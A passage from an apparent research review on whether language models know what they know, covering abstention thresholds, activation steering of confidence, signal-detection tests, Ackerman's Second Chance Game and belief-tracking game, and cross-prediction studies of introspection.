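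Kumaran and colleagues themselves estimate GPT-4o's threshold at about 77 percent. That figure roughly fits their larger equation, which also includes question difficulty and other features, so the threshold depends on which features the equation includes. The thresholds below for the other models assume a question of average difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy when it must answer | Share of questions it abstains on | Implicit threshold |
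|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 56% (confidence only) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

The models differ much more in how readily they abstain than in how much they know. DeepSeek was the most accurate of the four and abstained on four out of five questions.

The team also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, since so few abstentions make it hard to estimate what predicts them. But Llama may have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or it may not have used its confidence at all, and the data can't show which. The conclusions therefore apply only to models that abstain fairly often when given the option.

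Surface cues could still explain the curve, so the researchers added other predictors. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also scored how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and summarized the question's meaning and wording in ten numbers. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. But the controls are incomplete, because the ten numbers capture only 23 percent of the variation in the original summaries of the questions.

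A separate analysis of Gemma addresses this gap better. The researchers trained linear predictors to read the model's confidence from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Activations at the end of the question, before the options, didn't help predict confidence, but activations just before the answer explained 58 percent of its variation. So Gemma's confidence came from processing the options and not just from the topic or wording of the question. That confidence could still reflect cues in the options, such as how similar they are.

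### Steering the model's confidence

The causal test uses activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues ran it on Gemma 3 27B, because they needed direct access to the model's activations. They made the vector in four steps:

1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available.
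2. For each one, they subtracted its confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer.
3. They picked 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, balancing how often Gemma had chosen each answer position.
4. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt within each group and subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average.

Adding the vector should make Gemma act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma act as if it were less confident. The researchers tested both on 500 questions they hadn't used to make the vector. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of them. With the strongest steering towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5 percent, and with the strongest steering towards high confidence, on 7.0 percent. These figures are averages over a group of middle layers, where steering had the most effect.

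Gemma was only slightly more accurate when it abstained more often. Its accuracy was 59.2 percent when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7 percent when it answered 93 percent of them. These figures imply that it was right on about 51 percent of the additional questions it answered. The state that the vector changes strongly affects whether Gemma answers, but it is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

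### Does the vector just push the abstain option?

The gap behind the vector depends partly on the model's confidence in abstaining. In the large-gap group, average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the small-gap group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differ in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to choosing option 5, the abstain option. The vector might raise or lower that option directly, without changing Gemma's confidence in its answer. Ackerman had a similar worry about the letter T competing with the answer letters.

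Kumaran and colleagues defend their choice by citing the standard practice of taking a steering vector from the context in which it will be used. Gemma could abstain only in the second phase, so they argue that only activations from that phase contain confidence in the form that guides the decision. This is a good reason to expect the vector to work, but it doesn't show that the vector works through confidence in the answer.

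The team then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps. They measured two:

- **Confidence redistribution:** the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining.
- **Policy shift:** the change in how likely Gemma is to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

Redistribution accounted for 67.1 percent of the steering effect and the policy shift for 26.2 percent. There was also a direct effect that neither step explained. These parts don't sum exactly to the total effect because the model is nonlinear. The results were similar after controlling for question difficulty.

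The analysis doesn't answer the objection, because the redistribution measure also includes confidence in abstaining. Suppose Gemma's confidence is 0.37 in its best answer and 0.25 in abstaining. Steering could make Gemma abstain by lowering the first value to 0.22 or by raising the second to 0.40, with the other value unchanged. The redistribution measure is −0.15 in both cases, but Gemma loses confidence in its answer only in the first.

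A large share for redistribution is almost guaranteed. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than its best answer. Any steering that changes whether it abstains therefore has to change the gap between the two. If steering pushed directly on the abstain option, some of the effect would be counted as a policy shift, but some would also be counted as redistribution.

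A better test would take the vector from a task in which the model can't abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question, with no mention of abstaining. In a later prompt, it saw its answer and chose whether to show it to a user or withhold it. Kumaran recorded activations just after the answer in the first prompt. He made one vector by comparing answers with high and low stated confidence, and another by doing the same for token probability. He then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other.

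Subtracting either vector during the later decision made the model withhold more answers. Adding the stated-confidence vector had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model was withholding only about 15 percent of its answers to begin with. The model had no option to abstain when Kumaran recorded the activations, so the vectors can't simply be copies of a preference for abstaining. This experiment is the better evidence that something the model forms while answering has a causal effect on whether it abstains.

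It is unclear whether "confidence" is the right name for this state. In the earlier study, Gemma 3's activations from the first phase helped predict which questions it would later abstain on, even after the researchers controlled for its token probabilities and stated confidence. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77, which fell only to 0.75 when they controlled for the full distribution of probabilities over the four answers. The researchers don't know what the extra information is.

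### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the last phase of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues changed the threshold instead of the model's confidence. They told each model to estimate privately, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right, then give the answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold and choose option 5 if it was below. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

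All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they abstained on. For GPT-4o, confidence and the instructed threshold had about equally strong effects. The team summarized each model's behaviour by the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

break-even threshold = shift + scale × confidence.

If a model followed the instruction perfectly, its shift would be 0 and its scale 1, so at 80 percent confidence its break-even threshold, where it abstains half the time, would be 80. GPT-4o's shift was −97.6 and its scale 1.80, which gives a break-even threshold of −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46. It therefore abstained half the time when its confidence was 34 points above the threshold. At the same confidence, the break-even threshold was about 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek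 came closest to following the instruction on average, but its choices changed only gradually around its break-even threshold.

These results show that an instruction can change how much confidence a model needs to answer, but not that the model makes a private estimate and compares it with the number in the prompt. A larger number might just make the model more cautious in general, which would also raise abstention at every level of confidence. Raising the threshold by 10 points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1.1 points.

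The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on less than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80 percent abstention at that threshold, so the effect was not unique to the chosen wording. But Gemma's result shows what it can do with a well-chosen prompt rather than its usual behavior.

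### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with AUROC values from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Yet the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

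Kumaran designed his later study to explain this. He compared how well a confidence measure predicts two things about the same answer: whether it is correct, and whether the model later stands by it. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

If a measure has an AUROC of 0.75 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness, the gap is +0.15. A measure that predicts abstention only because it tracks correctness should usually have a small gap. Kumaran tested four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question. This gave eight combinations of model and question set.

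| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, as one of ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for stated numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98 percent of its ratings were 100.

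The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model honestly reports an unreliable estimate of whether it is correct, and abstains whenever that estimate is below 0.6. Its stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness poorly, so the gap is large.

Kumaran therefore looked at the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. Suppose that, given their token probabilities, two answers should each get a stated confidence of 0.70, but the model states 0.85 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The residuals are +0.15 and −0.15. If the residuals reflect further evidence about the answers, the first answer should be more likely to be correct than the second. If they are only noise, they should not predict which answer is correct.

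The residuals from the ten-label ratings predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In several combinations, answers with lower residuals were more likely to be correct, even though the model was more likely to withhold them. Kumaran also reversed the procedure. The part of token probability that stated confidence doesn't explain still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

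He concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right. His argument relies on measuring that evidence by token probability, which he chose because it was the best single predictor of correctness he had. Part of the link between stated confidence and the decision may also have a simpler source, because the prompts for both showed the model its own earlier answer, while the prompt for token probability did not. Any reaction to seeing that answer could affect both the confidence rating and the decision without affecting token probability.

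Activations from Gemma 4 fit Kumaran's account. Just after the model had answered, and before any prompt mentioned abstaining, a simple predictor of which answers it would later withhold, trained on its activations, had an AUROC of 0.94. A similar predictor for correctness reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROC for the later decision was 0.68, so most of this signal appeared after the model had received the options and answered.

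Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, all reasoning models, also showed the gap. For stated confidence, it was positive in 15 of the 16 pairings of these models with four question sets, with a median of +0.16. The residual analysis is less informative for such models because token probability is a poor measure of their uncertainty, as in Ackerman's tests of thinking mode.

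Kumaran also removed the "better safe than sorry" warning from the decision prompt. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2 to 34.6 percent, but the gap for stated confidence remained in nearly every combination.

These results are mixed evidence for the claim that choices reveal an internal confidence signal. They support the idea that an internal state drives the choice, but part of that state concerns what the model will do rather than whether its answer is right. A model could therefore abstain systematically and still be poor at judging what it knows.

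### Changing the risk of each answer

A model can also act on uncertainty by favouring the safer of two answers. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The prompt either mentioned no risk or said that one of the two answers carried a high risk. The models could not abstain.

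They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a certain answer. Take the speech-or-writing task. H is the share of written sentences that a model calls written, and F is the share of spoken sentences that it wrongly calls written. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

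d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart. The criterion c measures its bias against answering "written". If H is 0.80 and F is 0.20, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. If a warning about the risk of answering "written" then lowers H to 0.60 and F to 0.07, c rises to 0.61 but d′ only changes to 1.73.

The stable d′ shows that the model became more cautious by changing mainly the answers for which it had the weakest evidence. A model could reach the same criterion by switching 40 percent of its "written" answers to "spoken" at random, but H would then be 0.48, F would be 0.12, and d′ would fall to 1.12.

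GPT-5 shifted its criterion in the right direction on all three tasks. The criterion was below −0.6 whenever one answer was risky and above 0.6 whenever the other was. The other two models usually shifted in the right direction too, but some of their changes were too small or uncertain to count. Sensitivity (d′) was mostly stable, but GPT-5's differed by about 40 percent between some risk conditions on the deleted-word task. Dividing the criterion by d′ to account for this did not change the conclusions.

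So these models can take account of risk as well as evidence when the prompt describes the risk in words. The models You and colleagues tested, by contrast, barely responded to an expert's stated accuracy. But the evidence here is a sentence's ambiguity, which an outside reader might also notice. Servajean and Servajean changed the prompt rather than the model's internal state, so their result doesn't show that a private confidence signal caused the shift.

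In another experiment, the researchers asked the same models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each judgment. A model that is better at a task can more easily separate its right answers from its wrong ones with its ratings, so they adjusted for ability. They calculated the d′ an ideal judge would need to produce the same ratings and divided it by the model's actual d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information available for the judgment. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings used much of this information but did not use all of it.

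### Accepting work the model may fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar if its code worked or lose a dollar if it failed. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract.

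Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, and it could see its earlier contracts and their results. The models included GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve the task before estimating. They were all overconfident, expecting to succeed on more than half of the tasks even after a run of contracts in which about half their attempts had failed.

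Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 were earning much more by the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, though it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly no profit.

A model can earn more just by accepting fewer tasks. Suppose it accepts 95 percent of the tasks it can do and 81 percent of those it can't. It earns an average of 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.81, or 7 cents per contract. If it accepts 65 and 35 percent instead, it earns 15 cents. Its d′ is about 0.77 in both cases, so its profit doubles with no gain in self-knowledge. Rising profits in such a game are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what it can do.

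Working through a longer task didn't reliably improve the models' predictions either. In a separate experiment, ten models attempted software repairs that required many steps and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after finishing than at the first step.

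Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions about contracts were roughly rational, given the models' own estimates of success and some aversion to risk. The models accepted too much work mainly because they overestimated their chances of success. This is consistent with the models applying a threshold to their confidence, but the experiment asked for an estimate and a decision on the same contract. A model could therefore have based its decision on the number it had just written, whether or not that number reflected an internal signal.

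## Does a model know what answer it would give? The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model knows what answer it would give. A model could judge well whether it will be right without having any idea what it will say. Ackerman compares this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, when you are sure you know it but can't produce it.

He likens the game to retaking an old exam when you no longer remember your answers but have a marking sheet that shows which ones were wrong. It is sensible to see what answer comes to mind, assume you gave the same one last time, and choose another if the sheet shows that your old answer was wrong.

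### How the game runs

The question sets and models are those of the Delegate Game, and each model has already answered the questions in the baseline test. The new game then has three steps:

1. Ackerman shows the model one of those questions again, with a record of its earlier attempt but not the answer it gave.
2. He tells the model that its answer was incorrect and that it must choose a different one. He does this whether or not the answer was really wrong.
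3. The model answers again. It succeeds if the new answer differs from the baseline one, even if the new answer is wrong.

Suppose a model gave option A a probability of 0.97 at baseline. Detecting only that it was very confident would not help it, because that doesn't identify which of the four letters to avoid. It has to predict that it would choose A and then choose another letter, even though whatever made it favour A at baseline is probably still pushing it towards A.

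An answer can also change just because the text around the question has changed, as happened often in the Delegate Game. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version of the new game, in which he told the model, "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The model has no reason to switch in this version, so its change rate shows how unstable its answers are anyway. He then calculates how much of the remaining room for change the model used:

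normalised lift = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 percent in the game, its lift is 30/80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1, and one that changed no more often than in the neutral version would score 0. Dividing by the largest possible increase makes unstable models comparable with stable ones. A model that went from 60 to 75 percent would also score 0.375, because it gained 15 of a possible 40 points.

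Many of the models had a positive lift. Newer and larger models were more likely to succeed, though some lagged behind. The effects were modest, and even the best model changed its answers only about half as much as it should have. Neither the kind of question nor the answer format made a significant difference.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also compares two wordings of the prompt. With the milder one, the model was told that its answer was incorrect and asked to choose again, but it didn't have to give a different answer. The stronger wording, which required a different answer, raised change rates by only 3.0 percentage points on GPQA and 4.4 on SimpleMC. So most of the effect may come from telling the model it was wrong rather than from requiring a different answer.

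### Ruling out other strategies

A model could raise its change rate without knowing what it had answered, by choosing at random, choosing an option that looks implausible, or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman tests for each of these on the multiple-choice sets, using models for which he has token probabilities.

A player choosing at random should be right about a quarter of the time on questions it had previously answered incorrectly. Every model with a higher change rate did significantly better than chance on those questions, so none of them seems to have been guessing at random.

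The test for implausible choices is based on which answer a model switches to. After the model drops its original answer, three options remain, so it would pick its baseline runner-up a third of the time by chance. A model that favors implausible options should pick the runner-up less often than that. The four models covered in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* chose the runner-up in between 43.5 and 73.1 percent of their switches. The finished paper covers more models, some of which showed no clear preference for the runner-up.

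Noise is harder to exclude, because a small random disturbance would also tend to shift the model to its second choice. But noise should also spread the model's probability more evenly over the options, so Ackerman checks whether entropy is higher in the game than at baseline. In the interim results, GPT-4.1's entropy fell by 0.39 on GPQA and 0.20 on SimpleMC, while Grok 3's rose by 0.10 and 0.18. Most of the models whose entropy rose in the game showed no rise in the neutral version, which differs by only a few words. Ackerman suggests these models may be adding variability to make up for poor self-modelling, though he doubts a model can add noise on purpose.

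The table sorts the ten models by result. He ran two of them both with and without thinking mode.

| Result | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| Higher change rate, passed every test | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (no thinking) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini |
| Higher change rate, but entropy rose | Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking) | Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking), Gemini 2 Flash |
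| Higher change rate, but no clear preference for the runner-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (thinking), DeepSeek Chat |
| No significantly higher change rate | DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (no thinking), Claude 3 Haiku |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both sets. All three are OpenAI models, so Ackerman suspects that something in OpenAI's training encourages the skill.

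The entropy test may be too strict, though. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.91 at baseline and 0.03 to each of the three other options, for an entropy of 0.58 bits. If it knows for certain that it would have said A, rules A out and has no preference among the rest, its entropy rises to 1.58 bits, so it fails the test despite modelling itself perfectly. Ackerman's own predictions likewise leave open how self-modelling should affect entropy, so Grok 3 and Qwen 3 may be able to model themselves too.

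The tests may also be too lenient, because a model could pass them by treating the message as a clue about the question. If someone tells you that a stranger got a quiz question wrong, you might drop the most tempting option and pick the next best. You would often pick your own second choice and do better than a random guesser, and your choice needn't be noisy, but you would have used only your beliefs about the question. A model could do the same without representing anything about itself.

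A researcher could check this by telling GPT-4.1 that another model had answered wrongly and seeing whether GPT-4.1 still drops its own favourite answer. If it did so just as often, the Second Chance Game would be measuring how a model reacts to being told that an obvious answer was wrong. Ackerman reports no such comparison. His three tests make it likely that the successful models held back a particular answer, but they don't establish whether the models identified it as their own.

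### Why an unsure player should change 75 percent of the time

A player that doesn't know its earlier answer and picks one of the four options at random will repeat that answer a quarter of the time, so it will change 75 percent of its answers. Ackerman argues that a player that can simulate its own answer should change at least that many, because it avoids the simulated answer when the result is clear and repeats its old answer only by chance when the result is ambiguous.

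All the models changed well under 75 percent of their answers. In the example with a neutral rate of 20 percent, changing 75 percent would give a lift of 55/80, or about 0.69, compared with roughly 0.5 for the best model Ackerman tested. A player with no self-knowledge could still reach 75 percent by guessing, so something else must also be keeping the models on their old answers.

Ackerman also found that every model he could check was more likely to change an answer when its baseline entropy had been high, meaning it had been unsure. We would expect the opposite from people, who can most easily predict, and so avoid, the answers they are sure of. The interim report, which covered fewer models, had reported more changes at low entropy. But Ackerman notes that Kumaran and colleagues also found more changes at low confidence, in an earlier experiment that hid a model's first answer from it.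 He concludes that, at the least, the models simulate themselves differently from humans.

The models may not be simulating themselves. Suppose being told that its answer was wrong weakens a model's leading option by a small, fixed amount. That would put the second option ahead if the top two had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, but not if they had 0.97 and 0.01. The model would then change its answer at a moderate rate, switch to the runner-up, and change more often when it was uncertain, which is roughly what Ackerman saw.

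Unwillingness could have the same effect. Ackerman sometimes tells a model that its correct answer was wrong, and a model that is sure of that answer may decline to replace it with one it believes is false, even if it knows what it said. A version that asked for a different answer without calling the first one wrong would help separate inability from unwillingness.

### A separate skill from judging confidence

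Different models did best in this game and in the Delegate Game. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes the Claude models as overachievers in the Delegate Game and GPT-4.1 as oddly weak there compared with GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of self-modelling in the Second Chance Game. Ackerman concludes that judging one's confidence and anticipating one's answer are separate skills, and he considers the second rarer.

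The contrast may be partly due to how he measured the two, since the bias against delegating in OpenAI's models may have lowered their Delegate Game scores. He also couldn't apply all his strategy tests to GPT-5 or the newer Claude models, because their developers don't release token probabilities. So the finding that OpenAI's models are best at self-modelling leaves out some of their strongest competitors.

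When Grok 3 delegated a question but volunteered the answer it would have given, that answer often matched its baseline answer on SimpleQA. On GPSA, where answers are much longer, the two were often close in substance. In the Second Chance Game, however, Grok 3 didn't raise its change rate on either of these short-answer sets. Ackerman takes this as a possible sign that attending to an internal state and using it strategically are different abilities.

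But Grok 3's remarks are weak evidence that it can anticipate its answers. To write "I would have said Fenerbahçe", it has to generate the word "Fenerbahçe", much as it would when answering the question. The Second Chance Game is harder because the model has to give a different answer, and it fails if it produces the old one at all.

The game has no human scores, so the claim that people would change at least 75 percent of their answers rests on Ackerman's reasoning about how people simulate themselves. He lists a human comparison as future work. He also speculates that the models do poorly because they have no equivalent of the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals use both to recall facts and to simulate their own behaviour.

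### Newer models predicting their own answers

Nobody appears to have rerun the Second Chance Game on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a set of tasks in which a model forecasts its own behaviour, and ranked 18 models on them. In one task, the model has to say whether changing a prompt would alter its answer. The researchers check the prediction by running the model several times on each version of the prompt.

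GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, to a simple maths problem. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into the prompt, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately whether the statement would change their answer, both models incorrectly answered no.

In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its code for a small programming problem would use any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92 percent, mainly because it expected to call "max", but only one of five samples used any of them. It had mentioned the alternative way to write the code but wrongly treated it as rare. The model seems to have described the standard solution instead of its own habits.

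A model whose answers change under only 5 percent of the edits can score 95 percent by always predicting no change, so Zeng and colleagues measure how far each model improves on a simple baseline based only on that model's overall tendencies. Current models beat this baseline to a limited extent. On the task about changed answers, some small and mid-sized models beat several stronger ones, so the advantage that Ackerman found for newer and larger models may not extend to this kind of prediction.

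The researchers don't claim that models have privileged access. A model's forecast counts as correct whether it comes from an internal state, a cue in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave. The results do suggest that even 2026 models often can't predict their own answers, and a model that can't would struggle in the Second Chance Game.

### Acting on one's own ignorance

Knowing that one lacks a piece of information is a more basic kind of self-knowledge. Ackerman tests this in his 2026 study with a text game in which the player, A, has a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. Characters enter and leave a room, where they put objects in a bag, a box or a basket and move them around. Anyone in the room knows what happens there, while those outside learn only who enters or leaves.

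At the end of each scenario, Ackerman names the character who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can pass for free, or spend half a point to ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in it. The game has four conditions:

| Condition | What the player must work out | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
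| Self Knowledge | Whether it knows the current contents, or left the room while others stayed | Pass if it knows; otherwise ask the teammate |
| Teammate Knowledge | Whether the teammate knows the contents or has a false belief | Pass if the teammate knows; otherwise tell |
| True vs False Belief | Whether the absent teammate's belief is still correct | Pass if it is; otherwise tell |
| Teammate vs Opponent | Whether the character who has or needs information is on its side | Ask or tell a teammate; with an opponent, pass or lie |

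Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. He gave each model 26 kinds of scenario, ten times each, with different objects and containers. He balanced the conditions so that always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50 percent.

Ten people also played, and they did about equally well in all four conditions. Ackerman recruited them from chat channels about AI alignment and suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average.

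Without written reasoning, older models generally did badly. Newer ones did better at judging what others know, and the best matched or beat the human players there, but none did notably better than chance in the Self Knowledge condition. These are the percentages correct for five of the more capable models when they had to act without reasoning first:

| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent |
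|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |

Ackerman concludes that models have a specific deficit in representing themselves as players who may have missed something. He adds that children develop a similar ability only after age six, later than they learn to track other people's beliefs. Self Knowledge was also the only condition whose scores didn't correlate with those of any other condition.

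The five scores of exactly 50 percent suggest that these models always passed, which guarantees that score. Five models that were guessing would be unlikely to all get it. If many models always passed, their scores would hardly vary, and the lack of correlation with other conditions would be unsurprising.

Always passing can also be a reasonable way to play. Suppose the player saw an apple go into the box and then left the room while the others stayed. If it asks B and gets a truthful answer, it scores 0.5, which is one point minus half a point for asking. If it passes and answers "apple", its expected score is the probability that the apple is still there. So asking is better only if the player thinks the apple has more likely than not been moved. A model could know that its information might be out of date and still pass. The other conditions have less of this problem. A player that knows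 the contents and can see that its teammate has a false belief gains half a point by telling.

In one of his control experiments, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew or believed. The player's line gave the contents of the container when the player left the room and added that things can happen while the player is away. All five models in the table scored 100 percent on Self Knowledge. The payoffs were unchanged, so the models could evidently act on their ignorance once he had spelled it out. But the reminder may also have made them think a change was more likely, which would make asking worthwhile.

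In the other control, Ackerman directly asked the seven weakest models still available whether the player knew for certain what the container currently held. They averaged 73.8 percent correct, compared with 39.3 percent when they had to act. He interprets this as a gap between what models can report and what they can use. The payoffs could also explain the difference, since a player can truthfully say that it isn't certain and still decide that asking would lower its payoff too much.

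The deficit, whatever its cause, doesn't concern privileged access, because the story contains everything the player needs to recognise its ignorance and any other reader could work it out. This game tests whether a model can apply the rules to the character called "you", while the Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate an answer it can't see. Success at one doesn't seem to bring success at the other. GPT-4o Mini passed every test in the Second Chance Game but scored 46.7 percent on Self Knowledge.

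Written reasoning removed much of the deficit. The best models came close to a perfect score in all four conditions, and several matched the human players on Self Knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the player leaves. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to act at once. When it could reason first, it wrote that the others were still in the room and could have moved the apple, and it asked B.

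Ackerman found that models did better on Self Knowledge when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you", though models that used "I" very heavily tended to insist that they knew things. A reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, shows how much the payoffs can matter. The model works out that passing earns a full point if the brick is still in the bag and that asking earns only half a point. It considers that an opponent might have moved the brick, decides that this probably hasn't happened, and passes. Ackerman scores this as a failure of self-knowledge, although the model had recognised that it might be wrong.

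## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Ackerman scored the Second Chance Game against each model's own earlier answers, and Zeng and colleagues checked their models' forecasts in much the same way. Neither test could show privileged access, because neither compared a model's predictions of its own answers with another model's predictions of those answers. Cross-prediction adds that comparison.

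In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the version of this test that later researchers have copied and disputed. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples) to predict simple features of their own outputs. Each model then predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same facts did. The team took this as evidence of introspection and as a challenge to the view that language models only imitate their training text. They also hoped that people might one day find out how a model would behave in an unusual situation by asking it.

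### Earlier tests of self-prediction

Earlier results were poor. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a consistent model should give the same reply to a question as it gives when asked what its reply would be. They showed GPT-3 models the start of a text and asked them to pick out their own continuation from five options. Three of the other options came from other models, and the fourth was the original author's. In one example, a passage about a quilt begun in 1856 breaks off after the word "Other". The largest model, davinci-003, had continued with "notable figures whose" and had to distinguish this from options such as "famous quilts include" and "notable quilt authors".

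The three smaller models did no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, even though the prompts included one to ten examples with the right letter filled in. Davinci-003 recognised its own continuation 26 to 31 percent of the time on Wikipedia passages and 30 to 37 percent of the time on everyday dialogue. In a further test, GPT-4 reached 59.9 percent on the dialogues when the continuations were six words long.

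GPT-4's score may have little to do with self-knowledge. The other continuations came from a human author and three much weaker models, so GPT-4 could often have picked its own just by choosing the one it rated best. The options also included its actual words, so it had to recognise its output rather than predict it.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024 to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances, had two self-prediction tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, summarises the results. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did fairly well at predicting their output in a hypothetical situation. In the other task, models had to predict which of two equally fitting rules they would apply to a scenario, and all of them did only marginally better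 than chance.

A choice between two equally good rules is hard to predict from the scenario alone, so it is a good test of privileged access. But the models may also have scored low because their choices were unstable, in which case self-knowledge would not have helped much.

### The two-model design

The 2024 paper defines introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and that the training data neither contains nor implies. In the conference version, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) define it as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data by logic or by generalising from examples. They limit the claim to a model's knowledge of its own behaviour and set aside emotions and self-awareness.

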